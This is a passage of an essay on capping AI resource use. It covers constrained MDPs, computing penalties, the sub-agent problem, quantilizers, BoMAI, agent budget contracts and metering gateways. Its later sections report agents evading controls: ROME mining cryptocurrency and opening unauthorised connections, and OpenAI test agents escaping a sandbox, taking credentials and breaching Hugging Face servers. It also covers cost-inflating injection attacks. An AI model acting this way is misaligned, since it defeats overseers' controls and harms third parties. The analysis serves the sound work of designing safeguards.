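Researchers who train systems by reward usually write a cap as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a system that moves from one situation to the next, choosing an action in each and receiving a reward. The constrained version gives each action a cost as well. As *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) sets it out, the problem is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that will

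maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, an average over all possible outcomes, and d is the budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give this as the standard problem.

For safety, the trouble is the averaging. Suppose that d is 100 and a policy spends nothing 99% of the time and 10,000 the other 1%. Its expected cost is

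0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100,

so it obeys the cap. A system might well choose this policy. If spending 100 earns a reward of 1 and spending 10,000 earns 200, the gamble has an expected reward of 2, twice as much as spending 100 every time. Over a hundred independent tasks, the chance of spending 10,000 at least once would be 63%.

If costs can't be negative, a cap of d on average spending still keeps the chance of spending x or more to at most d/x. With d = 100, the chance of spending a million or more is at most 0.01%. But H(b), the worst harm a budget allows, applies only if no plan can exceed any limit, and a cap on average spending doesn't guarantee that.

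The usual formula also discounts later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a system that spends 10 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. It stays within a budget of 100, although it has spent 10,000 after 1,000 steps.

### Caps that hold on every run

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stricter rule. The system keeps a running total of what it has spent, and may take an action only if

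Pr[spent so far + cost of the action ≤ B] = 1,

where B is the budget. No run can then go over, as long as the system has the right costs. Once the running total is part of the system's description of its situation, ordinary learning methods can find the best policy.

This guarantee makes the system cautious. Suppose that B is 100 and the system has used 85. It cannot take an action that nearly always uses 5 but uses 20 one time in a million. It can never take an action whose use has no known maximum. This is why Khan's spending software has to reserve several times the likely price of each answer.

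A "peak" constraint limits the cost of each step and leaves the total free. The table compares the rules for a limit of 100.

| Rule | A 1% chance of spending 10,000 in one step | Spending 10 a step for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Expected discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Peak cost per step | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Running total | Forbidden | Forbidden |

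Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead propose that after every possible history, the expected discounted future cost must stay below a limit for the current situation. Their example is a robot that reaches a narrow passage full of people. The risk of collision averaged over the whole trip can be low even when the risk to people in the passage is high, so the rule requires the risk to be acceptable from that point onwards. It would exclude a policy that has a 1% chance of reaching a situation where finishing the job costs 10,000.

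A limit on expected future resource use does not cap the total if the allowance resets at each step. It also allows a random choice with a 1% chance of an action that uses 10,000 units, because the expected future use just before the choice is only 100 units.

Gan and Mandal also show that a system needs memory to use such a budget well. In their example, a system starts in one of two places with equal probability, and both lead to a third place, where the only rewarding action uses one unit of the budget. The limit on future use is zero units from one starting place and one unit from the other. A system that considers only its current place can never take the action, because it might have started from the place with the zero limit. If it remembers where it started, it can take the action whenever the limit was one unit, which is half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating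 the best policy without memory is computationally intractable in general. Their algorithm efficiently finds a near-optimal policy that uses memory, provided the owner tolerates small breaches of the limit.

### Penalties

A cap doesn't give a system any reason to use less than the limit. A penalty does, because each unit used lowers its score. The simplest version is to maximise

E[reward − λ × cost],

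where λ is the price of one unit. If the reward can be anything up to a billion, the system will pay for a billion's worth of resources. But suppose that the reward lies between 0 and 1, that doing nothing scores 0, and that λ is 0.01. No plan with an expected cost above 100 can then beat doing nothing, so the penalty works as a cap on average spending, with the same weakness for gambles.

The computing penalty that Houshalter proposed in *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* turns the problem round:

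minimise the computing used to find a plan, subject to a chance of success of at least 90%.

With this approach, nobody has to guess in advance how much computing a task needs. The threshold also gives the system a point at which to stop, unlike Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker, which keeps recounting its paperclips forever to become slightly more certain of the total. The approach only works if the task has a pass-or-fail test, because a goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible" has no threshold to reach.

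The post mentions the simpler method of running the AI repeatedly, with more computing power each time, until it solves the problem. If the allowance starts at one unit and doubles after each failure, a task that needs N units will take fewer than 4N in total. This overhead is modest, and the method needs no special goal inside the AI, but somebody still has to recognise a solution and decide when to give up.

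Under the post, a commenter asked why the plan that takes the least thought should be the safest, since the AI might find unsafe plans faster than safe ones. Houshalter replied that a less powerful mind could have come up with the same plan, and that ordinary humans aren't intelligent enough for people to worry about them taking over the world. This is a fair reason to expect fewer exotic catastrophes, but it doesn't rule out ordinary crime. Stealing paperclips from a warehouse may take less planning than finding a supplier, comparing prices and arranging delivery. Checking a plan for side effects also takes compute, so the penalty gives the system a reason to skip the check.

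Another commenter pointed out that if simple plans looked unlikely to reach 90%, the AI could go straight to complicated ones. Houshalter called that a feature, because the AI is supposed to use whatever the task needs. The penalty therefore sets no upper limit on capability, and a hard enough task would still require a very powerful system.

### The sub-agent problem

The known failure of this design, in which the AI produces a copy of itself without the penalty, is one case of a general problem. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described it in *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI told to achieve X within a certain number of computer cycles can comply by building a sub-agent that pursues X without that limit. The AI needs only enough cycles to build the sub-agent. It can avoid limits on energy in the same way. Sub-agents also defeat an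 off switch, since switching off the original does not stop them.

Copying a model to another machine to get around a compute budget would take little compute. Copying an 8-gigabyte model might take 10^11 operations, even at more than ten operations per byte. A 100-billion-parameter model uses twice as many to write a single token.

Armstrong doubts that anyone can define sub-agents well enough to forbid them. He asks whether the definition should include a corporation, an employee, a thousand scraps of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or an idea that spreads through a population and changes how people behave. If the definition is imperfect, the AI can build a kind of sub-agent that the definition leaves out.

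In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) tries to measure how much thinking a suspected sub-agent does. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. The AI will be asleep when someone announces the right door, but it can program a robot to go in its place. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement succeeds every time. The difference shows that the second robot processes information on the AI's behalf. Armstrong hoped to build a scale from such cases, but thought the idea would probably fail "without something more".

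Houshalter answered that humans are powerful minds that can't easily make sub-agents, partly because they can't read or copy their own brains, and that designers could likewise keep an AI from reading its own code. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but called it another point of failure, since a world that has built one AI will be full of tools for building others. That was a reasonable guess in 2015 and it has proved accurate, because an agent can now rent another company's model in seconds.

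Houshalter also noted that the AI would have to make its copy care about paperclips, which might be hard. This objection has some force for a neural network, because an exact copy would inherit any aversion to spending that training had produced, and removing that aversion without damaging anything else might take more training. But if the limit exists only in the software around the network, a copy running elsewhere would not be subject to it.

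One response is to limit the AI's effect on the world instead of the resources it uses. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for a general definition of "low impact" that would keep even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world extensively. Such a rule would allow sub-agents but keep them from having much influence. This works only if the definition of influence has no loopholes, and Armstrong later wrote a series, *Subagents and impact measures*, about ways sub-agents could get around such rules.

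### Releasing a budget in stages

Reay's 2018 essay *The advantage of not being open-ended* starts with a woodcutter who has a blunt axe and ten trees to fell. Sharpening is worthwhile until another minute of it would save only six seconds per tree, which adds up to one minute over ten trees. With a single tree, sharpening may not be worthwhile at all. Improving oneself before starting a task is a similar choice, and a fixed budget makes it just as easy to analyse.

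Reay imagines an AI that can improve computer programs, including itself, and has to improve a chess program. It gets its budget in stages:

1. In phase I it may use 10,000 processor cycles to read the task and propose how to divide the main budget. It then stops and waits for approval.
2. In phase II it improves itself.
3. In phase III it improves the chess program. Phases II and III share 10,000,000 cycles.

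A simple formula shows how the main budget might divide. Let T be the shared budget and x the part that goes to self-improvement, and suppose that each k cycles of self-improvement add 100% of the original productivity. The useful work is then

(T − x) × (1 + x/k), which is largest when x = (T − k)/2.

If k is 2,000,000, the best choice is to spend 4,000,000 cycles on self-improvement and 6,000,000 on chess. The AI is then three times as productive at chess, so it achieves as much as it would have in 18,000,000 cycles without improvement. But if the total budget T is no larger than k, the best choice is to spend nothing on self-improvement, so a tight enough budget removes the reason to self-improve without any rule against it.

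The person approving the proposal has only one division to check, and the AI is paused while they check it. If the AI were instead told to improve the chess program as much as possible, it could keep revising how much to invest in itself, and its decisions would eventually go beyond what people could anticipate. Reay adds that a fixed budget makes it easier to notice if the AI redefines a "cycle", for instance by sending part of the problem to another computer and treating the answer as data.

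The figures are only illustrative. A processor running three billion cycles a second would complete 10,000 cycles in about three microseconds, far too little time for a present-day language model to write one word. A more serious weakness is that approval comes before the self-improvement, so the approver sees only a forecast, not the improved system. Another pause between phases II and III would allow tests, but the program being tested would already be more capable. Reay also assumes the AI starts out willing to accept correction and does not hide its predictions. Reay says the approach would not suit an open-ended job such as running the planet.

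A reader points out a deeper problem in a reply. If no chess program is ever good enough, the AI always has a use for more resources, so it will search for ways around the limit. It might build a successor on another computer, talk its owner into a bigger budget or exploit a bug, and the owner can only hope that it fails. The reader argues that it is better to choose a goal that needs only limited resources.

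Reay partly agrees, because the essay recommends tasks with a definite finishing condition, such as chess puzzles. But the example instructs the AI to maximise the chess program's expected ability, which has no finishing condition. "Solve 95 of these 100 puzzles" would have followed the essay's advice more closely.

### Goals that need little effort

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* proposes defining a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Its example comes from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop.

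Suppose that the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. It keeps pouring because, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. This happens even though the goal looks like a task, with one cauldron, a deadline and a highest possible score.

Arbital's remedy is to accept any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95. The broomstick can then find a policy that is good enough, carry it out and stop. Economists and computer scientists call this satisficing. The remedy removes the need for endless effort but does not forbid it, because a policy that floods the workshop also scores above 0.95. It also does not rule out damage after one o'clock. Every process inside the AI would need the same remedy, since a routine for using memory "as efficiently as possible" is itself open-ended.

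A satisficer may also replace itself with a maximiser if that is a convenient way to reach its target of 0.95. Arbital's *Mild optimization* therefore adds the requirement that the AI not try very hard. When its owner asks for one pink car, such an AI paints one car pink and stops, without trying to make tiny improvements to its score.

One candidate is the quantilizer, devised by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It picks at random from, say, the best 1% of what might have happened anyway, rather than looking for the best result. Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that scores extremely well. A maximiser would always choose it, but a quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 times, because the best 1% contains 10,000 of every million plans. According to Arbital, the idea's main appeal is that a quantilizer would not treat building a maximiser as an equally good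 option. However, excellent results may be very unlikely in the ordinary course of events, so a quantilizer would often fall short of them.

These ideas restrict different things from a resource limit, and each leaves a gap.

| Approach | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | What the system uses | It may search hard for a way round the limit |
| Task | How much the goal rewards further effort | It may use far more than it needs |
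| Mild optimization | How hard it searches for the best plan | An easy plan may still do great damage |
| Low impact | How much it changes the world | It may go to extremes to shrink its impact |

The four approaches would work best together. A resource limit is the only one that engineers can already write down precisely, but it gives the system an incentive to find a flaw in the wording, which the others would reduce. Nobody yet has a version of mild optimization that stays mild when the AI can build other AIs. Arbital notes that a sufficiently intelligent lazy person might build an AI to do the work, because that would take less effort.

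### An agent with no use for outside power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) introduces Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that would have no reason to gather resources in the outside world even if it had unlimited computing power.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes, and in each one it tries to maximise only that episode's reward. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and every remaining reward is 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so money or machines outside can't raise them.

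However, BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into having someone change that memory later. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, past experience would fit this belief just as well as the true one.

The design deals with this by penalising memory. BoMAI compares many possible models of the world, and the starting weight of each is proportional to

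β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the memory the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more units of memory starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which the AI's words affect the outside world during an episode, and the outside world then affects its reward, should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. This is a resource penalty of an unusual kind, because it applies to the agent's theories and not to its spending.

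Cohen and colleagues' proofs assume that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, that any sufficiently accurate model giving BoMAI a reason to interfere with the outside world needs more memory than the true model, and that nobody tampers with the computer. Under these assumptions, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who demonstrates the work, and the probability that it eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

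The weak point of the proof is that it shows only that BoMAI eventually becomes safe, without giving a date. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to think that it would be safe before then. BoMAI is also impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Their evidence for the memory assumption is slight. It shows only that memory use rose with the size of the environment among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard.

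Even a perfect BoMAI could mislead its operator, because it gains from a convincing answer even if the answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since the operators could discover the fault and try again. That seems too relaxed for a vaccine recipe or a power station design, which the operator may use in the outside world before anyone finds the fault. The design does address the reader's objection to Reay, since it is meant to remove the AI's motive for getting round a limit. It is much better suited to an AI that advises someone in a locked room than to one that runs a shop.

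### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Many AI systems now delegate openly, with one agent splitting a job among several others. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their remedy is a contract with seven parts,

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

In the contract, the term I describes the input the agent receives, and O describes the output it must deliver. S lists the skills and tools it may use. R sets a limit on each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services or $5. T sets the starting time and the maximum duration. Φ contains the tests for success, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded. A contract becomes active once the resources are available, and ends when the agent succeeds,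 exceeds a limit, runs out of time or is ordered to stop.

An agent that delegates has to write contracts for its workers, and the workers' limits on each resource can't add up to more than the agent's own limit. Ye and Tan call this conservation. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and returning whatever a worker doesn't use to a common pool. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three workers could get 30,000 each. If one finished after using 20,000, the remaining 10,000 would go back into the pool.

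Ye and Tan tested this rule but did not prove it. Three agents worked in sequence on 50 research topics, and their allowances never added up to more than the total budget. This mainly shows that the software did the addition correctly. In one trial, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other agents had used the remaining 60,000 of a 100,000-token budget, the total would have been 116,000. The overrun was possible because the monitor can measure an answer's length only after the model has finished writing it.

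Another experiment compared agents on 70 programming problems. Some agents had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while others had no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited agents used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the others, and solved 37 problems instead of 42. That difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Token use varied so little across the limited runs that none can have reached 50,000, so the saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, and perhaps from messages telling the agents how much they had left. None of the experiments involved an agent that was trying to get around its contract.

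Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, supply a proof for a similar system. Their rule for every agent that delegates is

own spending + sum of the workers' budgets ≤ own budget.

The proof starts at the bottom, where an agent with no workers stays within its budget because a tracker stops it. If each worker and the agents below it stay within that worker's budget, then by the rule the agent above them stays within its own, and so on up to the top. The software can check all the budgets before any agent starts. In the paper's illustration, three workers get 50, 35 and 15 calls out of a total of 100, which leaves none for the agent in charge.

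The proof assumes that every use of a tool has a known, fixed cost. If costs vary at random, the proof guarantees only that expected spending stays within the budget, so once again a single run can exceed the budget even when the average doesn't.

Dividing a budget correctly doesn't prevent overspending either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, imagine a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. Both send their payments, but the reply to A's gets lost, so the software assumes that A has failed and gives its allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through. The system has made three payments instead of two, although every step looked reasonable at the time. Zhu and Wang would freeze A's allowance until there is proof that the payment did not happen, or cancel it for good.

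Small errors in the rules can let a system exceed its budget. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts a worker's allowance from its parent's, so that the same units can't be spent twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 units could give a worker −50 and end up with 150. The next version fixed this.

Some systems pass down limits on more than money and computing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings, including ones on irreversible effects and on how many times agents may delegate in a chain. The ceilings can only fall from one agent to the next, and an agent can't renegotiate them. Such a system also needs a shared running total, because ten workers with a ceiling of $100 each could otherwise spend $1,000 between them.

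All these schemes divide a budget among sub-agents that the system declares. Armstrong's problem concerns undeclared sub-agents, such as a copy on a rented machine or a person who does the system a favour, and these schemes don't count them. The list of permitted tools in Ye and Tan's contract may therefore provide more protection than its token limit does. An agent that can't make payments, rent machines or write to strangers has far fewer ways to create an undeclared sub-agent.

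## Holding a running AI to its budget

A written cap does nothing until some piece of software compares what an agent uses with what it may use, while the agent is working. For an agent built on a language model, most of the use comes from calls to the model. Each call sends the model some text and gets an answer back. The safest kind of meter handles a call the way a hotel handles a guest's card, blocking an amount on arrival and charging the real bill on departure:

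1. The meter estimates the most that the call could cost.
2. It reserves that amount, or refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it.
3. It sends the request to the model.
4. When the answer arrives, it records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.
5. When the budget can't cover another call, the agent has to stop or wait for a person.

At every moment,

budget = amount spent + amount reserved for calls in progress + amount left.

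Suppose an agent has a budget of 40,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000 per answer, and each answer actually takes 1,000. The requests get longer because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent must resend the whole conversation, including everything its tools have returned.

| Call | Tokens in the request | Reserved | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 33,000 |
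| 2 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 18,000 | 22,000 | Refused | 7,000 |

The agent has to stop with 7,000 tokens unused. A simpler meter that only checks whether any tokens are left would allow the fourth call, which would bring the total to 52,000 tokens, 30% over the limit.

A connection may also fail after a request is sent, leaving it unclear whether the model answered. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) keep the reservation in place until the meter can determine what happened, and do not let the agent simply resend the request.

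### Why the bill comes afterwards

Since the cost of a call depends on how much the model writes, the meter has to cap the length of the answer and reserve enough of the budget for an answer that long, though the cap may not cover hidden reasoning. The meter also has to estimate the length of the request, because providers split text into tokens differently and may add text of their own.

The cost of a whole job is harder still to foresee. If the first request has a tokens and each later one is d tokens longer, then n calls send

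n × a + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With the figures in the table, ten calls would send 240,000 tokens and twenty would send 880,000. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the bill but not the number of tokens. A limit on the number of calls is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on cost.

Khan tested this with a two-cent limit on an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Three popular agent frameworks limited the number of steps or turns, and two other controls checked spending only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's program, which reserves money before each call, never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one trial, but the program also stayed within its limit in another 160 runs that were more varied. A four-line counter that also reserved money first did just as well with a single agent,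 so reserving money before each call matters more than the rest of the program.

Reserving first can also block tasks while money remains. In a small live test with a limit of five cents, Khan's program let an agent finish 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, leaving about a fifth of the money unused.

### Why the meter sits outside the agent

An agent that can run programs on a computer can usually edit files there, including any file that records how much of its budget it has used. Even without a bad motive, it might spoil the count by restarting after a crash with the total back at zero, or by deleting the file while clearing disk space.

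Chen and colleagues therefore keep the accounts in a separate service, called a gateway, that the agent's owner controls. Every call has to pass through the gateway, which holds the passwords for the models and tools so that the agent can't use them directly. The accounts are based on usage records from the company that runs the model, not on the agent's own reports of its spending.

Those records can be wrong as well. Khan cites cases where providers left some usage out of their reports, and adds that a cancelled answer may never produce a final count. A limit that the provider enforces on its own servers is stronger, because no program on the customer's side can skip it. But it covers only that provider, so it can't add up spending at several companies, and it often applies to a whole account, so it can't divide the money among agents.

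### Sixty-three overruns

Khan's catalogue shows what goes wrong when these controls are missing or faulty. Khan chose 21 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched their public fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The projects generally had at least 1,000 "stars" (users' bookmarks). Of 167 candidate reports, 110 met the criteria. Sixty-three of these were confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026, and the other 47 were mostly requests for spending limits or admissions by maintainers that their project had none.

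A second person classified the reports independently. The two people agreed closely on each report's type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much less on causes, with a kappa of 0.44, so the following counts, which cover all 110 reports, are rough.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retrying a step over and over | 27 |
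| Wrong or missing information about cost | 22 |
| Conversations or prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that multiplied the cost | 13 |
| No way to set a spending limit | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media that used too many tokens | 6 |

The largest loss was about $2,150, by one user. Another user spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck in a loop while shortening its conversation history. In a third case, a component meant to observe an agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single call. Maintainers often fixed such faults within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it.

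The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects that had them. In a second search, Khan picked 20 projects by popularity alone and found possible cases in 12, though only one person classified them. Companies that keep their fault reports private don't appear.

Khan's remedy limits what any of these faults can cost, but it does not fix most of them. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, stays stuck until the money runs out. The remedy directly fixes only the faults in the table's fifth row, where the software had no spending limit. It also prevents a common programming mistake, in which several sub-agents draw on the same money at once. Khan wrote the program in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends the same part of it twice. This protects against careless programming, but Khan makes clear that it does not stop an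 adversary, because anyone who can run the function that creates budgets can create another one.

### Telling a model to spend less

A simpler approach would be to tell a model its limit and let it keep within it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. When told to use at most 256 tokens of reasoning, a small model called Qwen3-8B used 433, 69% over the limit. When allowed 1,024, it used only 735. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. The length of the reasoning seemed to depend much more on the problem than on the instruction, and extra tokens did not make the answers more accurate.

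*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that stating a limit did not reliably enforce it. Cutting off the reasoning worked better. When a model reached its limit, outside software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, forcing the model to answer. Many models did better with a suitable cut-off, since most of the benefit of reasoning came in the first few thousand tokens. However, the cut-off limited only the reasoning, and the answer could still use whatever remained of a separate 32,000-token allowance.

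Training can help a model stay within its budget. According to *BudgetThinker* (2025), a model without special training kept to its limits poorly, but one trained to use regular reminders of its remaining tokens did much better.

Agents show a similar weakness on longer jobs. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents knew they had five million tokens, but many used them all before finishing, and the software stopped them. When the researchers kept the stated limit but no longer enforced it, some of those agents produced much better work. For most agents, though, running out of tokens was not the main reason for weak results.

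One explanation is that models are bad at predicting what a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, programming problems and warehouse management. It then replayed each recording step by step and asked the same model to estimate how much more it would need, or to declare the task impossible. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. Models that were better at a task were not much better at estimating what it would take. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most searches, but its estimated range included the true figure only 23% of the time.

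The models were also slow to recognise failure, usually still predicting success after a failing run had used 60% of what it would consume. Stopping whenever a model declared its task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model's forecast may therefore help an owner save money within a limit, but it is too unreliable to replace the limit.

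### When an outsider runs up the bill

An attacker can make an agent overspend without changing its budget. Agents read web pages, documents and error messages, and an attacker who controls one of these can fill it with useless text or make a tool fail repeatedly. The agent may still finish its task, but its owner pays for the waste. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, an attack raised the cost of a query by as much as 658 times.

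Their defence divides a task into fixed steps before the agent starts, and gives each step one allowance. Retrying a step, restarting the agent or renaming it does not bring a new allowance. The agent can't declare a step finished, because the owner's software checks the business records to see whether, say, a refund went through. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can draw on a small reserve, which all the steps share and nobody can refill.

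They compared this design with an agent that had the same list of steps but no token limits. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, with no attack and under the strongest version of each attack.

| Condition | Tokens without limits | Tokens with limits | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Useless text added to several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
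| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The limits helped most against the enormous tool result. Under the first attack, the strict limits made the agent use fewer tokens but also finish fewer tasks. The reserve raised the success rate across the three attacks from 21%–31% to 55%–64%.

These results depend on the assumption that nobody can get past the gateway or take over the machine that runs it. That assumption is reasonable when an attacker only controls some web pages, but much less safe when the agent itself is good at breaking into computers.

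### Mining cryptocurrency during training

In all these cases, the agent keeps sending its requests through the meter but uses too much because of a bug or a bad estimate, or because someone tricked it. Current meters can stop these accidental overruns if they set aside the budget for each call before it runs. But if an agent deliberately obtains resources outside its allowance, or uses its allowance for another purpose, the meter may never receive a request it could refuse.

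*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own paper on ROME, describes a case that may belong to the second kind. ROME is an open-source model for agents, and the developers were training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It could run programs in a restricted environment on Alibaba's cloud. During training, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of forbidden network traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing long calculations.

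The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the alerts came back at irregular times over several training runs, and training records showed that the traffic always coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, the developers found that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had used chips assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The developers write that the agent had not been asked to do any of this and did not need to for any task.

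A quota on chip-hours would probably have missed the mining, because the agent used chips that the project already had, and an hour of mining counts the same as an hour of training. A drop in training speed might have revealed it, but according to the paper, many chips sit partly idle while the slowest attempts finish, and mining in those gaps would hardly have slowed the training. The firewall detected the mining by checking where the traffic was going, which didn't depend on how much computing the agent used.

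The cause is open to dispute. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of the training, which suggests that the agent sought resources as a means to its goal. But mining would help the agent only if it could spend the proceeds on its task or if mining led to a higher reward, and the developers have shown neither. The model might instead have repeated a pattern from its training data, since intruders often install mining software on computers they break into. Or some of the code it was working on might have contained hidden instructions. The developers say the task prompts didn't ask for mining, but that doesn't rule out instructions in the code.

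The training logs are evidence against an ordinary break-in. But in their account of the episode, the developers don't say how many chips were involved, for how long, or what the agent wrote about its reasons. The account is good evidence that an agent can misuse its allowance, but weak evidence that this one wanted more resources.

### The Hugging Face incident

The motive is clearer in an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and both ran without some of the usual safeguards. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

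| Resource | What the agents were meant to have | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No open access to the internet | Access to the public internet |
| Shared software server | Downloads of software packages | A message board and, for a time, an administrator's powers |
| Accounts | Those supplied for the tests | Other people's exposed credentials, including some from Hugging Face users |
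| Computers | An isolated test machine each | The use of 41 Hugging Face production servers |
| Data | The materials for their tasks | Four private code repositories and some internal data |

This is much closer to Omohundro's instrumental resource acquisition than the mining was, because the agents expected Hugging Face to hold datasets and solutions that would help with the test. In an earlier and even clearer case, in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach, so it tried to break through the shared server to get them.

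A token quota would have missed most of what the agents took. It would have counted the text they wrote while breaking in, but not the internet access, the borrowed accounts or the work done by Hugging Face's computers at its expense. A tight enough quota might have stopped the agents before they succeeded, but it would also have spoiled the test, which was meant to find out the most they could do.

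A limit on requests to the shared server had a better chance of raising an alarm. In early July, before the break-in, the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working, and a limit could have alerted staff sooner. But many agents shared the same login, so counting requests per login would not have shown which agents were responsible. After the failure, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and restricted requests to the server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages there. A list of short messages takes up almost no storage, so it would hardly have counted toward a storage limit.

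Metering an AI's resource use helps only if somebody acts on the readings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, but staff traced the activity to a test and decided that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signs that the company missed or did not act on. A separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research concentrates on how the agents worked together through the message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the server failure on 4 July, the clearest sign of excessive use.

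An allowance of zero is easier to enforce than a large quota. If an agent may not contact any outside computer, a single connection is a breach, and nobody has to decide how much traffic is suspicious. That rule exposed ROME. At OpenAI, network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent found a way round them through the shared server. The server was meant to be the agents' controlled route to outside software, much as the gateway in Chen and colleagues' design is the only route to models and tools. An agent that can take over such a service can use resources without limit, and may also be able to alter the records of its use.

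The owner of a stolen resource may also notice the loss before the AI's operator does. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

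## Holding developers and states to a compute limit

A developer that meters its agents' compute still decides how much compute to use for its next model. A government can limit that amount by law, but limiting how much compute it or its rivals use requires an agreement between governments.

A compute threshold requires a developer that trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute to test it or report on it, but the developer may still train a model a hundred times larger. A cap makes training runs above the limit illegal. Laws in the European Union, California and New York use thresholds, while caps are still only proposals.

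### Thresholds in law

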